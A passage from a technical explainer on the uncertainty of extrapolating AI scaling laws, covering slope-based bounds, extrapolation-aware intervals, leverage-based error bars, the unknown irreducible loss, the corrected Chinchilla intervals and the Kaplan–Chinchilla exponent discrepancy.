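|g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ |g1(x) − g1(c)| + |g2(x) − g2(c)| + |g1(c) − g2(c)|

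The slope limits cap the first two terms on the right at L1 and L2 times the distance from c to x:

|g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ (L1 + L2) × distance + |g1(c) − g2(c)|

Both curves fit the data, so the last term is close to zero and the possible disagreement grows in proportion to distance. The proof works with any measure of distance if the slope limits use the same one. If g2 is the true relationship, the bound also limits the error of a forecast made with g1.

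The bound is the most that two curves can disagree. At any distance from the data, they may disagree by much less or agree exactly. They reach the bound only if one curve rises as steeply as its limit allows all the way to the target while the other falls as steeply as it can.

### A bound for a loss forecast

Suppose a developer's runs center on an AI model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The target needs 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer plots log10 loss against log10 compute, where the scaling law fitted to C4 text has a slope of about −0.048 at the center of the runs if parameters and tokens grow in proportion. The developer therefore assumes that no plausible curve has a slope above 0.05 in absolute value.

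Two curves that agree at the center can then differ at the target by at most (0.05 + 0.05) × 4.5 = 0.45. Since 10^0.45 is about 2.8, one forecast could be up to 2.8 times the other. The loss at the center is 2.56, so the possible forecasts range from 1.5 to 4.3.

The upper part of that range exists only because the assumption lets loss rise with compute. If both curves must slope downward, each slope lies between −0.05 and 0, and the forecasts lie between 1.5 and 2.56. The largest difference is then 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225, a factor of 1.7. In general, if both slopes lie between m and M, the largest difference is (M − m) times the distance.

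The bound still allows forecasts of the loss to differ by a factor of 1.7, which is more than the whole improvement the C4 law predicts. Under that law, increasing compute by 4.5 orders of magnitude lowers the loss by a factor of only 1.3, to 1.98 at the target.

The developer can narrow the range further. If the C4 law's irreducible loss of 1.87 is right, the forecasts lie between 1.87 and 2.56, a factor of 1.4, though no run has come near that loss. King and Zeng also allow the distance to be measured from the center of a large enough cluster of data near the target. If the developer's biggest runs form such a cluster 1.5 orders of magnitude closer to the target, the distance falls to 3 and the factor, again for downward slopes, to 1.4. This requires the curves to agree at the biggest runs, where there is usually less data to check them against.

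Each of these reductions comes from an added assumption, which a forecaster should state when reporting the narrower range. Some assumptions are easy to defend, such as that loss falls with compute. Others may be chosen for convenience, and King and Zeng warn against theories for which "I derived it from theory" means "I made it up".

Rival scaling laws have usually stayed much closer together than the bound allows. In *Predictable Scale*, for example, the errors of Farseer and of the law by Hoffmann and colleagues imply that their forecasts for the six test models were on average at most 3.2% apart. With slopes of up to 0.05 in either direction, the bound would allow a gap of 26% after one order of magnitude. The two laws differ so little because both are based on the assumption that loss falls smoothly toward a floor. Their agreement is some reassurance, but both could be wrong if that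 assumption is false.

### Where the bound fails

The slope condition rules out jumps. A curve that jumps has no finite limit on its slope, so nothing restricts how far it can move between the data and the target. King and Zeng make an exception for jumps that a predictor already marks, such as a yes-or-no variable for a new training method, but the exception helps only if the forecaster knows where the jump is.

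Steep thresholds cause nearly the same problem. The S-shaped curve for benchmark scores does have a maximum slope, d × k/4. If the score can rise by 75 percentage points and k is 20, this slope is 3.75 per unit of loss. Two curves with slopes up to that size can be 75 points apart after the loss changes by only 0.1. That is the full range of the rise, so the bound is useless. But if a forecaster has seen only the flat beginning of such a curve, the observed slopes suggest a limit near zero, and the bound looks tight just before the score rises sharply.

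Curves that reach infinity at a finite date, which some AI timelines use, also violate the condition because they get steeper without limit as the date approaches.

An exponential never reaches infinity, but its slope on a raw scale keeps growing, so it has no useful limit. A time horizon of 110 minutes that doubles every 207 days grows by about 22 seconds a day. Seven doublings later, it grows by 47 minutes a day. Any slope limit taken from past data would soon be far too low, and the forecaster could set one high enough for the target date only by already knowing how fast the horizon will be growing then.

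On a logarithmic scale, the exponential is a straight line, so limiting the slope limits the doubling time. If two curves agree today and their doubling times stay between 166 and 240 days, the ends of METR's confidence interval, they will differ by a factor of at most 6.6 after four years. This bound is usable, but it assumes that progress will neither level off nor speed up beyond that range.

### Taking the limits from the data

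*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) estimates slope limits from the data, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose them by judgment. The simplest version of the method assumes that the true curve's slope outside the data stays between its lowest and highest values inside the data. The method estimates these two slopes and draws a line with each from every data point toward the target. If the assumption holds, the true value lies between each pair of lines, so the method keeps the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper ones. Within the data, the interval between these bounds shrinks to the fitted curve. A second version does the same with curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes.

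The assumption can fail badly on a scaling law, even though it sounds cautious. Suppose the C4 law is true and a developer has noiseless runs from 1.2 × 10^18 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, again with 20 tokens per parameter. On logarithmic scales, the slopes in this range go from −0.080 to −0.048. At the target of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.5 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, the law gives 1.98. The slope version's interval of 1.12 to 1.56 is far too low, and the curvature version's interval of 2.17 to 2.37 is too high.

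Both versions fail because the curve flattens as it nears the irreducible loss. Beyond the data, its slope is gentler than any the developer has observed, which the slope version rules out. The curvature also fades, so the curvature version bends the curve upward too strongly. A forecaster who assumes only that loss keeps falling, at a slowing rate on these scales, gets an interval of 1.56 to 2.56. That interval contains the right answer but is about as wide as the earlier bound for downward slopes. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest adding shape constraints like these in future work.

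Their method did well on two real data sets from other fields, one relating the size of a tree's crown to the dry mass of its leaves and one relating the measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to their age. They divided each data set into eight parts, either at random or by size, and predicted each part from the other seven. Four standard methods for 80% prediction intervals had good coverage on the random parts. On some of the parts divided by size, which required extrapolation, their intervals contained too few of the observations. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

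Pfister and Bühlmann also measure extrapolation by dividing the width of their interval by the typical size of the noise. Unlike a plain distance, this score ignores predictors that have no effect on the outcome. They tested it in simulations where half the test points lay outside the data. When points were admitted in order of distance to the nearest observation, prediction errors rose sharply once the half inside the data had been admitted. When points were admitted in order of the new score, about three quarters could be admitted before errors rose sharply, because some distant points were still predictable and scored low.

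They acknowledge that nobody can check the central assumption from the data. AI data would add further difficulties. The method needs enough observations to estimate slopes, and the simulations used between 100 and 1,600. Large grids of small training runs can supply that many, but a set of 12 frontier systems is too small. The method also does not allow extrapolation in categories, so it cannot be used for an architecture absent from the past runs. And the forecaster must find a scale on which past slopes are a fair guide to future ones. For time horizons on a logarithmic scale, the assumption would be that future progress is never slower than the slowest observed pace or faster than the fastest.

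### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often map soils or species across a continent from a few hundred field samples, so parts of the map may have climates that no sample covers. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the error measured on the samples should hold on average.

Their method first puts all predictors on a common scale and weights each by its importance in the fitted statistical model. It then computes the dissimilarity index, which is the distance from the target to the nearest observation divided by the average distance between observations. To set a threshold, the method uses the groups from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one group of observations, fits the statistical model to the rest and measures the error on the group held out. For each observation,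 it computes the index using the nearest observation in another group. The largest of these values, excluding outliers, is the threshold, and targets with an index below it belong to the area of applicability.

The threshold is 0.65 for the six training runs, with equal weights and each run held out in turn. The larger target has an index of 0.46. It is outside the hull but inside the area, because it is closer to its nearest run than the runs are to one another. The Chinchilla-sized target has an index of 1.85 and is outside the area.

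Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe with known true values. Inside the area, prediction errors matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside they were much larger. In one case with 50 samples and an outcome that ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index was less informative about differences within the area. Using it to estimate the error at each location explained only 21% of the variation on average.

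The size of the area depends on how the researcher forms the cross-validation groups. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed ten samples around each of 50 locations. Holding out random samples gave a cross-validation error of 0.019 and a small area, because most held-out samples had close neighbors among the remaining samples. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. In both cases, the true error inside the area was only slightly higher than the cross-validation error.

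Forecasters can test a scaling law by holding out some runs and predicting them from the rest. If they hold out random runs from a dense grid, they measure the error for targets about as close to the grid as its own runs are to each other. To estimate the error for a target with 100 times the compute of the largest run, they should hold out their largest runs and fit the law only to runs with at most a hundredth of the held-out runs' compute. Even then, they measure the error over a different hundredfold gap, and the curve may bend between the largest run and the target.

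The method would need other adjustments for AI data. In a 2020 preprint of the same work, Meyer and Pebesma note that taking logarithms of the predictors can greatly change the area, even when it leaves the predictions unchanged, so the forecaster has to choose the scale first. They also note that the index depends only on the nearest observation, so one isolated point gives the same value as a dense cluster at the same distance.

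Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) address the second problem in *Estimation of local training data point densities*. They count the observations within the threshold distance of the target, much as King and Zeng count those within one geometric variability. In two simulations, error estimates based on this count explained 74% and 71% of the variation in the true errors, against 57% and 40% for the dissimilarity index. In their map of plant species in South America, parts of the Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but very few similar samples.

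People forecasting AI will often have data like those from the Amazon. If the only large system in a data set is one frontier model with published results, a target close to that model has a low dissimilarity index, but the count of nearby data points is only 1. The forecast can then be no more reliable than that single measurement.

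## Error bars when the scaling law has the right form

Distance measures show only how far a target is from the data. If the functional form is right and only the constants are uncertain, regression theory can also estimate how large the forecast's error is likely to be. In that case, the error grows fairly slowly with distance, provided the forecaster knows the irreducible loss.

The simplest case is a power law with compute as the only predictor. The forecaster subtracts the irreducible loss from each measured loss to get the excess loss. On logarithmic scales, the excess loss falls along a straight line as compute grows, apart from some noise. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the runs.

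### Four pilot runs

Let u1 to uK be the logarithms (base 10) of the compute of K pilot runs, ū their mean and u* the logarithm of the target's compute. The leverage of the target is:

leverage = 1/K + (u* − ū)² / [(u1 − ū)² + … + (uK − ū)²]

If the runs scatter around the true line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the fitted line at the target (the typical size of its error) is s times the square root of the leverage. The 1/K term reflects uncertainty about the line's height, which shrinks with more runs. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope has little effect near the middle of the data, but the effect grows in proportion to the distance from there.

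Suppose a developer has four pilot runs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 orders of magnitude of compute above the smallest. The mean of these four values is 1.5, and the squared distances from it sum to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. For a target at 6, which needs 1,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run, the leverage is 1/4 + 4.5²/5 = 4.3.

| Position of the target | Leverage | Standard error of the line | Standard error for one new run |
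|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (middle of the data) | 0.25 | 0.50s | 1.12s |
| 3 (last pilot run) | 0.70 | 0.84s | 1.30s |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.22s | 1.58s |
| 6 | 4.30 | 2.07s | 2.30s |
| 9 | 11.50 | 3.39s | 3.54s |

The last column is for prediction intervals. A new training run has its own noise, which adds 1 to the leverage before the square root is taken.

Going from the last pilot run to a target with 1,000 times its compute multiplies the standard error of the line by only about 2.5. If measured excess losses typically miss the line by 1%, the line's forecast of excess loss at the target will typically be off by about 2%. Far from the data, each further factor of ten in compute adds about 0.45s to the standard error.

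The developer also has to estimate s, and four runs provide little information about it once two constants have been fitted. A 95% prediction interval must therefore extend 4.30 standard errors in each direction, rather than the 1.96 needed if s were known. At the target, this widens the interval from 4.5s to 9.9s on either side of the forecast.

The formula also assumes that every run has independent noise of the same size. Measurements taken at several points during one training run are not independent, because they share much of their error. A forecaster who counts them as separate runs will get error bars that are too narrow.

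### Runs at the ends of the range

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight of run j is 1/K plus (u* − ū)(uj − ū) divided by the same sum of squares as before. The four weights for the target at 6 are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. They sum to 1, and their squares sum to the leverage, 4.3.

If the largest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the forecast rises by 1.6%. The same error in the smallest run makes the line slope down more steeply and lowers the forecast by 1.1%. These two runs account for 88% of the forecast's variance.

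Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use these weights to plan experiments. Their example has the same four evenly spaced scales and a target one step beyond the last. This gives weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the second scale has no influence on the forecast. They then work out how to divide a fixed compute budget for finding good training settings among the scales. When a run at each scale takes four times as much compute as a run at the scale before, the largest scale should get fewer runs than the third but about three times as much compute, and the second needs only one run. They have not yet tried this plan in practice.

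Developers can also lower the standard error at the target by changing where they put their runs. Two runs at 0 and two at 3 would lower it from 2.07s to 1.58s, but with no runs in between, developers could not detect any curvature. Adding a fifth run at 4 to the original four lowers it to 1.34s, while repeating all four lowers it to 1.47s. The fifth run takes nine times as much additional compute as repeating the four.

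### When the irreducible loss is unknown

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the irreducible loss. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same runs, and small runs contain very little information about it.

Suppose the law fitted to C4 text, which has an irreducible loss of 1.87, is exactly true. A developer has four noiseless runs with 1.2 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, each using 20 tokens per parameter, with losses of 4.21, 3.43, 2.91 and 2.56. The developer doesn't know the irreducible loss, so they assume a value, subtract it from each loss, and fit the best straight line to the logarithms of the results.

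| Assumed irreducible loss | Largest miss on the four runs | Fitted loss at the last run | Forecast at 1,000 times its compute | Forecast at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.5% | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| 1.87 (true value) | 0 | 2.56 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| 2.00 | 0.6% | 2.57 | 2.14 | 2.04 |

Curves fitted with the two wrong values of the irreducible loss miss the pilot runs by only about 1% of the runs' excess loss, so noise of 1% could easily hide the misfit. But at 1,000 times the compute, the wrong values shift the forecast by 0.07 to 0.08. That is nearly twenty times the standard error from leverage, which would be about 0.004 with the same noise if the irreducible loss were known. As compute grows further, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts approaches 0.30, the gap between the highest and lowest assumed values.

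Even the largest pilot run has an excess loss of 0.69, which is too far above the floor to locate it. Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band around an extrapolated loss curve, but they hold the floor fixed, so a developer who has to estimate the floor needs a wider band.

### Hundreds of runs on small AI models

Lourie and colleagues studied how these errors arise in real training runs. They trained language models at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, and fitted scaling laws to the four sizes up to 34 million. They used the 67 and 134 million parameter models to make decisions about their method and kept the 268 million parameter models for the final test. Because training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the test models used about 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit.

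A scaling law of this kind describes the best loss that a given size can reach. Finding it takes a search over hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that a developer chooses before training. At each of the four fitted sizes, Lourie and colleagues tried more than 800 random configurations. They then checked what would have happened with a smaller search:

- With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible.
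- With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one reliably.
- With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, it was accurate.

In the full search, the forecasts for the 268-million-parameter models had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character, the unit of loss in this experiment. The scaling law appeared only with a thorough search, but other refinements then improved the forecasts. For example, lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut their squared error by 98%.

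An incomplete search causes an error that the leverage formula doesn't cover. The formula assumes that errors average to zero, but stopping a search early can only make the best loss found too high. This affects small models most, because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poorly tuned small models can therefore make a forecast too optimistic. In the four-run example, if poor tuning makes the smallest run's excess loss 5% too high, the forecast at 6 comes out about 5% too low.

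The number of configurations needed depends on how many hyperparameters really affect the loss near its best value. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if 100 configurations are enough when two hyperparameters matter, about 14 give the same accuracy when only one does, and about 860 are needed for three. In their experiments, the effective number of hyperparameters fell toward one as models grew. Smaller models therefore need more thorough searches, but each configuration also takes less compute to train.

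Even thorough searches did not give a precise estimate of the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same form of law to separate samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far from it because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Every curve used the same architecture, training text and functional form, so the differences came from chance alone. Lourie and colleagues conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off, and that researchers should not choose between designs by comparing extrapolated final losses.

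### Two architectures that trade places

One of their comparisons shows the danger. The transformer, the standard architecture of language models, has normalization layers that keep its internal signals in a stable range. In the original design, these layers come after each block of computation (post-norm), while in most later models they come before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

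Lourie and colleagues trained both versions at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. They fitted the laws once with a separate irreducible loss for each architecture and once with a shared one, and the two fits predicted the held-out runs about equally well.

They then refitted the laws to all three sizes. Pre-norm did better throughout the tested range, but the forecasts beyond it depended on whether the two designs shared an irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when each design had its own value, whereas pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew with compute when they shared one. The two fits give a developer opposite answers about which design is better at large scale, and the held-out runs could not distinguish between them.

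If the irreducible loss is the unpredictability of the text itself, it should be the same for every architecture trained on that text, which is a good argument for a shared value. But the fitted constant also includes the loss from anything a particular architecture cannot learn at any size, and that could differ between designs. Lourie and colleagues favor pre-norm because it did better near the data, where the laws are most reliable, and was easier to tune. This seems a sensible way to decide, but they already knew which design the field had chosen, so the case illustrates their method more than it tests it.

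### A successful forecast in particle physics

At moderate distances, a forecast can succeed even if the irreducible loss is almost unknown. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied AI models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They fitted a law of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law to 136 points, each the best result for one combination of model size and compute budget. Each of these runs used at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute.

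The largest error was 0.66%, for the smallest of the five models, and the average was 0.26%. For the largest model, with 397 million parameters, the law predicted a loss of 0.757 and the measured loss was 0.758. The new runs differed from the fitted ones in ways that could have made the forecast less accurate. They processed 32 times as many jets per training step and made 2.8 passes through the data, while the fitted runs made less than one.

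An error below 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because the five measured losses ranged only from 0.786 to 0.758. Guessing 0.772 for all of them would have given errors below 2%. Predicting the improvement from the smallest scale to the largest is a harder test. The law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.024, and it fell by 0.028, which is still a good result for an extrapolation of this length.

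Uslu and colleagues could not determine the irreducible loss. Their best fit put it at practically zero, but other ways of fitting gave values up to about 0.2 and matched the data almost as well. This uncertainty had little effect on their forecasts because they didn't extend far enough for it to matter. Raising the irreducible loss from 0 to 0.2, while keeping the curve's level and slope the same near the middle of the fitted runs, changes the forecast for the largest model by less than 1%. The choice would matter a great deal for forecasts much farther out. A law with no irreducible loss implies that classification errors eventually vanish, which Uslu and colleagues note is impossible because some jets of different origin look alike.

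### What published intervals leave out

Uslu and colleagues also give intervals for the exponents, using a procedure from Hoffmann and colleagues. They refitted the law to 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the points, and reported the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. For the exponent on parameters, this range is 0.14 to 0.29.

Such a range is likely to be too narrow, because any two subsamples share most of their points and so their fits differ less than fits to fresh data would. For an estimate that behaves roughly like an average, the spread between 80% subsamples is only half the true standard error. The usual bootstrap avoids this problem by drawing as many points as the original data set contains, with replacement, so some points repeat and others are left out.

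But a bootstrap covers only the uncertainty that the resampling reproduces. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on collections such as satellite photographs and driving scenes. They used runs with at most 50 million image presentations to fit laws predicting the models' accuracy on later classification tasks, then tested the laws on runs with up to 400 million. On one satellite collection, their own law had an average error of 0.93 percentage points over 24 held-out configurations, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.4.

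Barseghyan and colleagues computed this interval by resampling the 24 held-out configurations 10,000 times and recalculating the average error each time, without refitting the law. The interval therefore covers only how much the average depends on which configurations they tested. They state that it leaves out uncertainty from fitting the law and from training seeds, the random numbers that determine a model's starting values and the order of its data. They trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure the effect of seeds. The held-out results may also be less independent than the resampling assumes, since runs with different budgets can share the early part of their training.

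The interval is useful for judging the law's past performance, but it is not an error bar for the next forecast. To get one, a forecaster could repeat the whole procedure on each resample, including the hyperparameter search and the estimate of the irreducible loss, and then add the noise of a single new run. Conformal methods, described in the next section, build intervals directly from errors on held-out runs. Neither approach protects against a change in the training data.

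### The intervals in the Chinchilla paper

The best-known intervals in this field were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fitted loss formula to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this result using data recovered from a published figure. They read parameters and compute from each point's position and loss from its color. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five as outliers from the main fit.

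Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. That gives an 80% interval about 0.046 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann and colleagues published. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the narrower interval would take about 2,500 times as many runs. Besiroglu and colleagues put the total at 600,000, though the unrounded width gives about 510,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500.

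A lead author on the original paper later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs when it should have summed them. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early on every resample, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the interval was very narrow.

Stopping early also distorted the estimates themselves. The published irreducible loss was 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues found 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the published constants give a loss of 1.92 and the new ones give 1.97. With 1,000 times more compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, the forecasts are 1.77 and 1.86.

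The error also explains why the loss formula disagreed with the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other methods. The correction therefore leaves the paper's main advice unchanged, but a reader who trusted the narrow interval would have been confident in the wrong exponent.

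Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, repeated the check with a program that reads data from the drawing instructions stored in a figure, and arrived at the same correction of the interval. Both replications used data from the original paper, so they confirm the calculation but add no new training runs.

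## Error bars when the form of the scaling law is unknown

Leverage is calculated assuming the functional form is correct, and a few pilot runs are rarely enough to confirm that it is. A curve too slight to notice in those runs can shift a distant forecast much more than noise does.

### A bend that four runs cannot rule out

The four pilot runs in the last section lay at 0, 1, 2 and 3 orders of magnitude of compute above the smallest, and the target lay at 6. Suppose the true curve bends slightly upward, so that the first and last runs are c above the straight line and the two middle runs are c below it. Least squares gives the same line with or without these shifts, because they cancel out in both the line's height and its slope. The quadratic that produces them adds this amount at position u:

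c × (u² − 3u + 1)

The expression in brackets equals 1, −1, −1 and 1 at the four runs. At the target it equals 36 − 18 + 1 = 19, so the forecast moves by 19c. The table compares this shift with the straight line's 95% interval, assuming the noise s is known.

| Position of the target | Line's interval, either way | Shift if c is half of s | Shift if c equals s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4s | 2.5s | 5s |
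| 6 | 4.1s | 9.5s | 19s |
| 9 | 6.6s | 27.5s | 55s |

The interval widens roughly in proportion to distance, while the shift grows with its square.

The developer can look for the bend in the residuals, the gaps between the runs and the line. Adding the outer two residuals, subtracting the inner two and dividing by four gives an estimate of c with a standard error of s/2. If c equals s, a standard test at the 5% level detects the bend only about half the time. If c is half of s, it detects the bend about one time in six. A developer who has to estimate s from the same four runs would detect a bend of c = s only about one time in eight.

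Zhao and Ren recommend checking residuals for trends and repeating runs with different random seeds before using the fit to plan a larger run. Repeating runs helps. With four runs at each position and a known s, the test would detect a bend of size s 98% of the time, but the runs would take four times the compute.

The developer can also estimate the bend as a third constant instead of assuming it is zero. The 95% interval at the target then extends about 19s in each direction, nearly five times as far as before. Most of the straight-line fit's apparent precision therefore came from assuming that the bend was zero.

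### The irreducible loss as a bend

An irreducible loss is a bend of this kind, because it makes a power law flatten on logarithmic scales as compute grows.

The law fitted to C4 text gave losses of 4.21, 3.43, 2.91 and 2.56 for four noiseless runs. If a developer forgets the irreducible loss and fits a straight line to the logarithms of these losses, the first and last runs lie about 2% above the line and the middle two about 2% below it. At 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, the line gives a loss of 1.53, while the law gives 2.07. The line's value is below the law's irreducible loss of 1.87.

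With noise well under 2%, the developer would notice the bend but would still have to decide how it continues. A quadratic fitted to the same four points forecasts 2.22, which is too high because the quadratic keeps bending upward while the true curve levels off.

The choice also changes the exponents that researchers publish. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the data from Hoffmann and colleagues give an exponent on compute of about 0.15 if the law has an irreducible loss and about 0.05 if it doesn't. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the irreducible level by 29% under the first law, and the whole loss by 11% under the second. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 1,000 times more compute lowers the loss only from 1.97 to 1.86, while a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 would lower it to 1.39.

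### Two laws for the best model size

Developers have already sized large AI models using a misleading curve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found power laws over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale and concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. According to later work by Porian and others, described below, this law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

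Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent at about 0.50. One of their methods was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time, find which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values, and fit a power law to those sizes. With 1,000 times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger, a difference of about a factor of five.

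Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule, the plan for lowering the learning rate during training. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this and other explanations with over 900 training runs. They imitated the original setup, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line accounts for.

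| Setup | Exponent | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Match learning rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.997 |

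The imitation gives more than 0.73 because the 2020 paper's direct fit was 0.88, which the paper then lowered to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size.

The errors were largest for small models. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, took about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models did best with fewer tokens than that, or not many more, so they spent most of their training warming up. A fixed batch size also left them with only a few hundred training steps. Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected as a cause, made little difference.

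All five lines fit their points almost perfectly, and the interval for the imitation is only 0.03 wide. Neither the fit nor the interval showed that the exponent was too high. Chinchilla's compute budget was about 23,000 times the largest in these experiments. Two power laws with exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 that agreed at that largest budget would give model sizes that differ by a factor of about 30 at Chinchilla's budget.

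*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows how a power law can appear to fit data that don't follow one. The 2020 paper had left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model, but about half of one with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song removed the embedding parameters from the law by Hoffmann and colleagues and simulated models ranging from 790 remaining parameters to 1.58 billion. Without embedding parameters, the relationship between compute and the best model size is no longer a power law. But a power law fitted to the simulated models has an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020.

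Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. So they attribute most of the gap to parameter counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute a large part of it to warmup and tuning. The two explanations may differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the higher, unadjusted one. Both groups conclude that learning rate decay was not the main cause.

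Porian and colleagues recovered an exponent near 0.50 without any larger runs, so better measurements at small scale would have been enough to find it. But a forecaster can make such corrections only after suspecting an error, and the straight line gave no reason to suspect one.

### Rival laws on expensive runs

Since a good fit proves so little, researchers compare scaling laws by fitting them to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) did this for six laws on nine data sets. Four came from the paper's own experiments on images, physics and short stories, and five from published studies of language models. One test held out the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute, and another held out the runs with the most distinct training examples.

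They designed one of the six laws themselves:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = A/N^a + B/T^b + G × N^g/D^d

T is the number of training examples, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When h is small, the loss is close to E plus a multiple of h, much as in the law by Hoffmann and colleagues. When h is large, the loss approaches but can't exceed L0. The last term in h represents overfitting, in which a large model memorizes a small data set and does worse on new examples.

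The table gives typical errors on the runs that used the most compute, for five of the nine data sets. They are root mean square errors in the natural logarithm of the loss, so 0.02 means about 2%.

| Law | Farseer runs | Chinchilla runs | Runs in the 2020 style | TinyStories | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law with E, A and B | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.331 |
| Additive law adjusted for repeated data | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.335 |
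| One predictor, with a ceiling | 0.104 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.331 | 0.295 |
| Broken scaling law | 0.104 | 0.067 | 0.122 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Farseer | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.127 | 1.363 |
| New law with overfitting | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

TinyStories is a collection of simple stories, and MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits. Errors ranged from 0.005 to 1.48 across all data sets and both tests. The largest error, a factor of more than four, was Farseer's on MNIST, where some runs repeated the same few images thousands of times. Farseer was not designed for such repetition. The new law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

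How well a law fitted the available runs was a poor guide to its error on the expensive runs. When Bryant and Liu fitted the laws to all the Chinchilla runs, the four best had errors between 0.014 and 0.018. The same four laws had errors between 0.008 and 0.023 on the expensive runs. On TinyStories, the new law fitted the full data better than the adjusted additive law, with an error of 0.076 against 0.085, but its error on the expensive runs was more than twice as large.

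*Skaling* gives a similar warning. Its law raises the sum of the two familiar penalties to a power k before adding the irreducible loss:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

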